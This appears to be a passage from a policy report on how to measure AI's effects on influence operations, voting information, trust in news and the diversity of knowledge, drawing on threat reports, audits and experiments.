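OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the model's work from the rest of the campaign. In February 2025, somebody registered a website for the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

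The site also published reports on different countries, using an index of "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. OpenAI's models wrote neither the articles nor the reports.

The operators used ChatGPT for promotion. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English posts, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. They published the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, some under the institute's name and others through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. ChatGPT also wrote replies to real people on Substack, usually with a request to follow the institute.

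One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including Lahme Ente, and asked for summaries of what the channels were doing.

OpenAI judged the campaign's reach by public view and follower counts. The posts typically had few views and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, but the ban could not remove the website or the channels.

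The follower counts are hard to interpret. Some followers may be fake, others may never read the posts, and many of the rest may have agreed with the channels before following them. The whole audience also cannot be attributed to ChatGPT, since its known contribution to several of the channels was a logo and some summaries.

### How investigators rate reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, to rate influence operations. The scale has six categories, from content that stays within one community on one platform to content that spreads very widely. The lowest-rated operations below are LKM's and a pair of Chinese campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

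| Operation | Evidence of an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on American data centres and tariffs (OpenAI) | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
| LKM's fake news sites (Anthropic) | Little engagement with most of at least 8,913 articles | Two |
| Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network (OpenAI) | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | Top of Three |
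| Articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina (OpenAI) | Single-digit engagement on Facebook, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low end of Four |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily FM broadcasts, also carried by local news outlets | Four |

The scale measures how content spreads, not how many people see it. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but Rybar's operation ranks below the Argentine one because no mainstream outlet picked up its content.

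Investigators also seem to apply the categories differently. OpenAI put the Burke Institute in Category Three because there were some signs that it had reached a real audience. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in the same category after finding matching videos on several platforms, although it had no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them.

The scale helps investigators decide which operations need attention first. It does not measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, so a high category does not mean that the operation is severe in the AI Act's sense.

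### What low engagement can show

Most of the content in these cases attracted few real people. This is some evidence that easily produced text is not enough to move public opinion, but weak evidence that AI-assisted operations have no effect.

Nobody can count the operations that escape detection, and those that companies catch may be the careless ones. The Chinese user's reports mentioned models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own computers, where an American provider cannot monitor their use. Şimşek (2026) adds in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* that AI makes deceptive campaigns faster and larger, while detecting and attributing them remains slow and costly.

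Enforcement also lowers engagement figures. Anthropic believes it stopped LKM's network before the sites could build an audience, so their low engagement does not show what would have happened if the network had run for another year.

Even a complete list of influence operations would not include a comparison group. If 150,000 people see a post from a pro-Russian account before an election, researchers still need to know how those people would have voted without it to measure its effect. Comparing them with people who did not see the post is unreliable, because the account's followers already differ from other voters.

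Small effects would be hard to detect even with random assignment. If a campaign moved the vote among the people it reached from 50% to 50.5%, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each of the exposed and comparison groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would almost certainly miss a shift of this size, which could decide a close election.

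Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its selection as "the most notable and novel threat activity", so its cases are not a representative sample of misuse. OpenAI's report on the Chinese campaigns covered criticism of the data centres that AI companies need and a related network of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed users' data. OpenAI had a commercial interest in publicising both. Its findings may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell how many other operations with equally small audiences it left out.

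### What counts of AI content can show

The amount of AI-made content is not a measure of its influence. Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than double the figure for July 2024, according to AP's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US*. Part of the increase could come from better detection, or from propagandists using AI for work they used to do by hand. The count also does not measure how many people saw the content.

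In the Rybar case, OpenAI found that an operator had generated seven posts with a single prompt, and that six X accounts had each published one. The most viewed post was published by an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed was published by an account with 827 followers and got 57. This is not a clean test because the texts were not identical, but the difference in followers explains the gap in views much better than the use of AI, which all six posts shared.

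View counts can also be faked. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake X accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. Its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official, which Anthropic could not verify. Those figures are poor evidence of reach because they would partly count artificial views generated by the company's own software.

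AI's contribution is easier to see where an operation already has an audience. Staff at Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor, and some of its text aired on television. They also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude. Measuring the model's effect would require comparing what these newsrooms broadcast with what they would have broadcast without it, which nobody has done.

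### Voting advice from chatbots

Unlike covert operators, popular chatbots already have an audience. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to McQue's 2026 NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that requests for advice on how to vote make up only a tiny share of conversations, at least with Claude.

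Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for a non-profit organisation, using real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story.

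Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. An average for "AI" is therefore a poor measure of any one provider's risk. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Harm from wrong answers about voting is unusually easy to measure because questions such as when registration closes have a correct answer. If real questions resembled those in the audit, about 5,900 of every 100,000 answers on voting logistics could mislead someone. Fewer votes would be lost, since some people check the official website and others would not have voted anyway. After the election, researchers could ask people who had used a chatbot whether they had tried to vote and failed.

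Political slant is harder to audit. Bot Mutiny recounts a test by NPR in which four of five chatbots, when pushed, produced lists of candidates to vote for. Such a list may simply match the preferences the user described. To find a slant, auditors would have to repeat the request many times with different stated preferences and check whether the chatbot favoured one party more than those preferences justified.

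Because no one planned these errors, a provider would probably assess them only as a risk to democratic processes, not as harmful manipulation. The AI Act's high-risk category offers little help, since it covers systems "intended" to influence elections or voting behaviour. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) criticises that limit because intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses. The organisation wants the Code to make "civic discourse and electoral processes" a separate category of systemic risk, covering threats such as false content about voting procedures.

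### Why the experiments show larger effects

In the experiments described earlier, one conversation with a chatbot often moved opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. The threat reports document no population-wide effect close to that size. These findings are compatible because most of the operations published articles and short posts, while the experiments tested conversations with people who had agreed to take part.

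A rough calculation shows how much exposure and attention matter. Suppose the most-viewed Rybar post had offered its 150,000 viewers a dollar to talk to a persuasive chatbot. At the response rate in Chen and colleagues' advertising test, slightly under 1%, about 1,300 would accept. If each moved by ten points, the average shift across a country of 50 million adults would be less than 0.0003 points. A hundred equally successful posts, all reaching different people, would produce a shift of less than 0.03 points.

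Competing messages would probably reduce the effect further, since voters also hear from candidates, friends and news organisations, and rival campaigns can use the same models.

Fraud may be a better guide to what happens when operators do hold people's attention. In one scheme, probably run from Cambodia, paid advertisements sent Indonesian men to a flirtatious chatbot, which passed them on to Telegram, where human scammers using ChatGPT and automated accounts pressed them for money. The scammers' own messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. A scam can succeed with a few hundred victims, but very few elections are close enough for that many voters to change the result.

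### Data that would narrow the gap

Providers can see what operators ask a model to write, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens once an operation goes live. Platforms can see who views the posts, and researchers can ask people what they believe. Studying influence requires all of this information about the same operation.

A provider could give a platform the text that a banned account generated, and the platform could find matching posts and count the real users who saw them. Researchers could not ethically show propaganda to a random group of voters, but they could compare people who opened the app just before the platform removed a post with people who opened it just after. These groups should be fairly similar, so a difference in their later opinions would be better evidence of the post's effect than a view count. The earlier calculation still applies, so such studies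 would need very large samples or data pooled from several operations. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already allows approved researchers to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks.

Measure 3.5 of the Code could supply the provider's part, since it requires signatories to keep gathering information about a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects after release, including in their own products. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as privacy-preserving log analysis, social media monitoring, records of users who break the rules, and support for outside research.

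For an election, a provider could use such monitoring to report how many people in each member state asked about voting and what share of a sample of the answers was wrong. It could also report how many suspected influence operations it investigated, alongside those it chose to describe publicly. The figures on election conversations with Claude suggest that a company can produce some of these statistics without publishing anyone's messages.

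However, the measure does not require these statistics, and a signatory might rely on user feedback forms, which are nearly useless for detecting manipulation that users do not notice. The AI Office would have to ask specifically for election data, early enough for providers to start collecting it before the campaign. Logs would still not cover anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

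## Studies of trust in news

It is harder to find out whether chatbots have made people trust the news less than to check a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline against an official website. Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what people say and do, and politics, social media and journalism itself also affect it. Unlike the first draft, the final Code does not name loss of trust in the media, but a provider may still have to assess it as a risk to society as a whole.

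### What counts as a loss of trust

People can distrust "the media" and still believe the newspaper they read every day. In the five countries where general trust in news fell most in 2026, it fell much further than trust in any single news brand, according to the *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford.

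Neither attitude shows whether people can tell true reports from false ones. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans rated articles about their country as more likely to be true than other participants did (3.45 versus 3.04 on a five-point scale). Their ratings were more accurate than those of other participants for the true articles and less accurate for the fake ones.

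Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, separated the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to disbelieve. They used two scores from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of false stories called false) − z(share of true stories called false)

c = −½ × [z(share of false stories called false) + z(share of true stories called false)]

The function z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who calls 80% of the false stories and 20% of the true ones false has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of zero. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. A negative c means that a person tends to call stories false, whether or not they are.

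In a study of 897 Canadian adults, some participants watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with AI, while others watched a video about AI art or no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, four real and four AI-generated fakes. Participants were barely better than chance at telling them apart, with an average d′ of 0.15 (0 is chance). The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, for real and fake items alike, and did not improve people's ability to distinguish them. The evidence for a general shift towards disbelief is fairly weak, because c, a measure of bias towards answering "real" or "fake", did not differ significantly between the groups.

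Whether such a shift does harm depends on how much of what people read is false. Suppose a reader believes 90% of true stories and 50% of false ones, then becomes more sceptical and believes 80% and 40%. With these invented numbers, the reader makes the following mistakes per 100 stories:

| True stories out of 100 | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 12 | 21 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
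| 20 | 42 | 36 |

Scepticism leaves readers worse informed when nearly all stories are true and better informed when most are false. Losing trust in a feed full of fabricated videos is sensible, so a regulator should not count every fall in trust as harm. An experiment in which half the items are false, like the Canadian one, also misses most of the harm done by disbelieving real news.

### The survey trend

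*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Newman, Solaiman and colleagues, 2023) suggests measuring trust with surveys, including repeated surveys across countries. The Reuters Institute runs such a survey every year, with about 2,000 people in each of 48 markets, mostly countries. In 2026, 37% of respondents said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest share since the institute began asking in 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 markets. Over the same year, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%.

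Chatbots do not easily explain the timing of the fall. Trust held at 40% for the three years before 2026, even though chatbots were already spreading quickly, then dropped by three points in one year. Some other possible causes are also much older than chatbots. Trust in parliaments, for example, fell notably after the 2008 financial crisis, and people who lose faith in institutions may also lose faith in the news. The Reuters Institute also points to unstable politics, divisive elections and politicians' attacks on journalists in the countries with the largest falls.

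Comparing countries also doesn't support the claim that chatbots lower trust in news. Trust fell by five points in the United States and the United Kingdom and rose by two in Spain, according to GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), a summary by a network of investigative journalists. Chatbot use for news did not grow in the first two countries but doubled in Spain. Three countries are too few to prove much, and AI could still have lowered trust in the United Kingdom through fake videos on social media, which people can see without using a chatbot.

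Comparing users with non-users would be misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. About 38% of people who use chatbots for news are "news lovers", the survey's most engaged group, compared with 22% of all respondents, and trust has held up better in that group. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using a chatbot may increase people's trust in it, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

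Even basic figures depend on the question asked, so a provider could choose whichever figure suited its risk report. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in the UK used chatbots for news each week. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the communications regulator Ofcom. The institute counts only standalone chatbots, not AI summaries in search engines. Trust figures also vary widely. Only 6% of the institute's UK respondents trusted chatbots' answers about news, while just over a third of UK adults told the BBC in 2025 that they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

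### Audits of news answers

Auditors can measure AI assistants' errors much more directly than surveys can measure the effect on trust. One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?"

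Journalists at the broadcasters scored 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view that was not in the source) and context. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
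| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45% of answers had a significant issue, but not all of these were inaccurate. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, as the combined rate for the other three assistants was about 34%.

When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as a factual source and linked to a video from a different publisher. A reader might reasonably blame Radio France for the error, which could damage the broadcaster.

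The study has some weaknesses as a measure of ordinary use. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their material where possible. Few users would do this, and it gave the assistant more chances to misattribute something. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences. They did not score summaries by human writers, so the error rates have no human baseline.

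The BBC had tested the same assistants a few months earlier, and the share of answers to its questions that had significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the full audit by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures, which are now too old to describe current models.

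Later test results are more mixed. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Search is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise look there for answers. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get facts right but still make conspiracy theories look legitimate through poor context and judgement.

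None of these audits measured trust. The closest evidence is the BBC's survey, in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People often predict their own reactions badly, and few would notice the error. But complaints about particular errors can be traced to a company. Şimşek describes how Apple reportedly suspended its AI-generated news alerts after the BBC complained that they attributed false stories to the broadcaster.

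### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Experiments can show whether AI changes trust, though researchers usually tell people about AI rather than deceive them with it. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers each took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One quiz asked them to pick out AI-generated images from three pairs of pictures, and the other asked where news pictures had been taken. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right and 88% of the others.

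Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted news slightly less, including news from *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The 2025 paper gives the fall in trust as 0.1 standard deviations, but Campante, Durante and colleagues' slides from July 2026 give 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 from an average of 2.91.

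Yet these readers visited the paper's site more often. The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to their browsing and subscription records. Daily visits rose by 2.5% in the first few days, but the increase was no longer statistically significant from the sixth day. After five months, roughly 3% of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4% of the other group. The relative difference is large, but in a sample of this size it amounts to fewer than 40 people.

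The researchers explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet is somewhat unreliable. AI fakes add Δ to the unreliability of an ordinary outlet, but only αΔ to that of a careful one, where α is between 0 and 1. If Δ is 10 and α is 0.4, the ordinary outlet becomes 10 units less reliable and the careful one only 4. Readers trust both outlets less than before, but the careful outlet's advantage in reliability grows by 6 units, so they have more reason to read it.

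This is good evidence that trust and use can move in opposite directions. It is weaker evidence about the general public, since 94% of participants were already subscribers. People who read no newspaper might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news. Doing badly in the quiz may also have affected how readers behaved, although people who found the other quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy.

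The effect on trust may also be short-lived. A survey in February 2026, with a different and much smaller sample, found no remaining difference in concern or trust. However, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* averaged 2.997 out of 3 in that sample, so the survey could hardly have detected a change.

The quiz tested awareness of AI fakes in general, so it gives little evidence of how convincing any one model's fakes are. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and Santos Silva, 2025) reports a June 2023 experiment in which 1,601 people in Spain and the UK rated false news articles. Their trust in an article did not differ significantly by whether a person or ChatGPT had written it, but it did differ by the article's topic and the reader's politics. Newer models may write more convincingly. But if AI text is only as believable as human text, its main contribution to distrust would come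 from its volume and from people's knowledge that it exists.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. Researchers call the benefit of such a claim the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports survey experiments on this effect with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when the report was in writing, but had little or no effect when there was a video.

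The experiments predate today's video generators, so the video result may no longer hold. It probably depended on people believing that video was hard to fake. The Canadian experiment gives some reason for concern, because its participants became more suspicious of real news items with pictures after seeing what AI could do.

The liar's dividend is awkward for regulation because nobody has to generate anything. The politician's denial is plainly strategic, but no model wrote it and no provider has a log of it. The companies that made fakes easy to produce helped make the denial plausible, as did news reports warning about fakes. A provider could help a little by making its own output easy to identify, but an unmarked recording could still be fake, since other tools leave no marks.

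### AI labels

AI labels are meant to help people base their trust in content on how it was made, and Article 50 of the AI Act requires them for deepfakes. They can also make people less likely to believe true content. Toff and Simon (2023) showed Americans real AI-generated news articles, with and without a label. People trusted the labelled articles less, even though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. Listing the sources behind an article removed most of this effect.

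*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

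Readers seem to treat an AI label as a warning about quality, although it only describes how the content was made. If newspapers use AI more and label it honestly, measured trust in news could fall without any decline in accuracy. A provider that counted labels only as a safeguard for trust would miss this drawback.

### Attributing distrust to AI models

By a rough calculation, people switching to chatbots could account for only a small part of the three-point fall in overall trust in news in 2026. About 20% of people trust news from chatbots and 22% trust news on social media, compared with 37% for news overall, so overall trust should fall as people move to these sources. But only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. If all of them had switched in the past year, and trust in their new source was 20 points lower than in the one they left, overall trust would have fallen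 by 0.2 points. A provider with half of those users would account for 0.1 points.

The same calculation attributes a larger effect to social media and video networks. The share of people who use them as their main source rose from 22% to 30% in five years, which would lower trust by about 1.6 points. The calculation simplifies by treating overall trust as an average of trust in people's main sources. But an ordinary survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points, so no national survey could detect one provider's contribution.

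This leaves out AI's other effects on trust in news. Models help people make fakes, but platforms spread them, and how much the models add to the harm depends on what would have circulated without AI. Assistants may also weaken publishers financially. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to data cited by the Reuters Institute, though AI summaries are only one possible reason. If newsrooms then cut their reporting and readers trusted them less, several steps would separate any model from that loss of trust.

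Publishers are responsible for some of the distrust. Across the institute's markets, the share of people who thought the media covered immigration badly was 11 percentage points higher than the share who thought they covered it well. Chatbots did not create that dissatisfaction, but a third of people who use them for news ask them whether a source is reliable. A model that wrongly rated a careful newspaper as unreliable could directly damage trust in it.

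### What a provider could report

A provider can measure its model's errors far better than it can measure how much the model contributes to national distrust of news. Before every release, it could have independent journalists score the model's answers to a fixed set of news questions in each major EU language, counting invented reports and misattributed quotes separately from missing context. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a planned series of reports from the AI benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. A series is more useful for this purpose than a single audit. The provider could also track publishers' complaints and the time it took to correct each error, and test how its model rates the reliability of well-known outlets.

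To measure effects on people, the provider could run an experiment with users who agree to take part. Some would get answers with prominent links to the original reporting, and others would get the ordinary version. Weeks later, both groups would judge a set of news stories, most of them true, and rate their trust in several outlets, so that the provider could tell a loss of trust from an improvement in judgement. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, as in the later *Süddeutsche Zeitung* figures, would take about 6,300 people in each group. This would be a large sample for a university study but a very small share of a popular chatbot's users.

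The results would apply only to the provider's own product and to the difference between the two versions, so they would not justify a numerical estimate of the model's effect on trust across the EU. The Code does not require one, since it accepts qualitative estimates and criteria for this kind of risk. For example, a provider could commit to delaying a release if the new model attributes invented stories to real news organisations more often than the old one does.

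## Studies of uniform and oversimplified knowledge

An AI assistant that gets every fact right could still leave its users knowing less if it drops qualifications or gives everyone the same one of several reasonable accounts. The first draft of the Code put both problems in one phrase, but they are different harms. Homogenisation means that the answers different people get become alike. Oversimplification means that an answer loses the qualifications and depth of its source material. The two can occur separately, as with identical copies of a careful encyclopedia article, which are uniform but keep their depth, or a collection of varied slogans, which oversimplify.

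Researchers have to compare many answers to detect homogenisation, but they can detect an oversimplification by comparing a single answer with its source.

### Measuring diversity

One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes, one for each text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

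Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three answers to the same question have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each embedding is a vector of length 1, so the similarity of two answers is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. This is 0.8 for the first and second answers, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third. The average is about 0.47. A higher average means the answers are more uniform.

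The other method is to count distinct claims and give less weight to rare ones. Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for counting species, does this with the formula

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of each claim. The result is an "effective number" of claims. In this invented example, two chatbots each explain the fall of Rome 100 times.

| Main explanation | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
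|---|---|---|
| Invasions | 25 | 85 |
| Economic decline | 25 | 5 |
| Civil wars | 25 | 5 |
| Disease | 25 | 5 |
| Effective number of explanations | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Both chatbots know four explanations, but most users of Chatbot B will hear only about invasions.

Counting themes and comparing embeddings can give different results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared survey answers from people and language models. The AI answers looked richer by number of themes, with four in the typical AI answer and one in the typical human answer. But the AI answers' embeddings were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35 for the human answers. Embedding similarity can also hide disagreement, because texts on the same subject tend to score as similar even if they contradict each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives the example of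 two answers that both describe a "linear graph" in mathematics as a path but define it in incompatible ways. People rated their similarity at only 2 out of 5.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known study of uniform answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for slogans, stories and ideas. The researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

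As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost anything would look uniform by that standard, since answers to the same request share a subject, a vocabulary and a format. They searched the original answers for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Some real uniformity therefore remains, but much of the similarity score comes from answering the same request.

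Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original study's main example. Jiang and colleagues had described the models' metaphors for time as two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of the original answers they examined used the river and about 3% used weaving. One dominant answer with many rare ones is, if anything, more uniform than two groups, but the rare answers show that the models can produce alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and says that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

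Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers than the models. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of the answers they received came from language models.

Other studies compare models with people, though on narrower tasks. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that maths problems from six models were 41% to 112% more similar to one another than problems written by people. The models' feedback on essays was also more uniform, with corrections making up 56% of their comments, compared with 25% of human comments. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), stories that people wrote and revised in turn scored 0.53 for diversity, compared with 0.19 for stories that only AI wrote and revised.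 Wenger and Kenett also found that models' responses to standard creativity tests were less varied than people's, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026).

*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), however, found that most models continued the same story in varied ways when asked repeatedly, although a few, including Gemini 3 Flash, often produced similar continuations. Overall, the evidence that models vary less than people is fairly good for creative and teaching tasks, but it has little bearing on factual knowledge, where originality doesn't matter.

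### Claims about the world

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, directly measured epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of real-world claims in a set of answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, always in English, and used another model to split the answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that implied each other and calculated Hill-Shannon diversity for each topic.

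The researchers cut the samples down to the same estimated coverage, meaning that each captured the same proportion of what its model tends to generate. Samples of equal size would have understated the diversity of the most varied models, because rare claims appear only in large samples.

Newer models generally gave more diverse answers than older ones in the same family, except for Alibaba's Qwen models. GPT-5's answers were the most diverse, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The first 40 Google results for the same topics contained 3,110, about 19% more. Letting a model read web pages before answering also increased diversity, adding about 656 effective claims to an average of 940. Large models gave less diverse answers than small ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training data and repeat it.

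This is better evidence about knowledge than the metaphors are, but a high diversity score is not always good. An invented fact counts as a new claim, so a model could raise its score by making more mistakes. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity must be weighed with accuracy. The search baseline also describes what many people would see collectively, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about one topic.

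The results also make it harder to say whether the risk is "specific" to the most advanced models in Hacker and colleagues' sense. Newer models do better here but larger models do worse, so the answer depends on whether the AI Office compares models by age or by size.

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about national figures and events in eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local ones significantly more for none. Reading web pages helped most with topics from a few countries, including the United States, probably because the researchers had searched from there. An average across all topics would hide this kind of narrowing, which matters in the European Union because it has 24 official languages.

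### Writing with AI

Uniform output could matter less if people added their own ideas to it. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested this with 293 people who wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

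Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8% and for usefulness (roughly, whether the story could become a published book) by 9%. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories of writers with access to AI were more similar to one another, by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale for those offered one idea and 0.7 for those offered five. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using AI while the group's stories become more alike.

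The increase in similarity is small in absolute terms, but it is about a tenth of the range in similarity among stories that people wrote alone. It would probably grow with the number of writers and the amount of help they take. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that collective diversity fell as more people worked with the same AI agent. Closer interaction between person and agent helped preserve diversity, as did giving people agents that behaved differently.

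Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as GPT-4 essays did. It also cites a brainstorming experiment in which ideas developed with ChatGPT tended to be alike. None of this work followed writers long enough to show whether they stayed closer to the AI's ideas when they later wrote without it.

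### Overgeneralised summaries

Research on oversimplification has a clearer standard, because a summary can be compared with the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a finding: dropping a quantity or a limit on who the finding applied to, restating a past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

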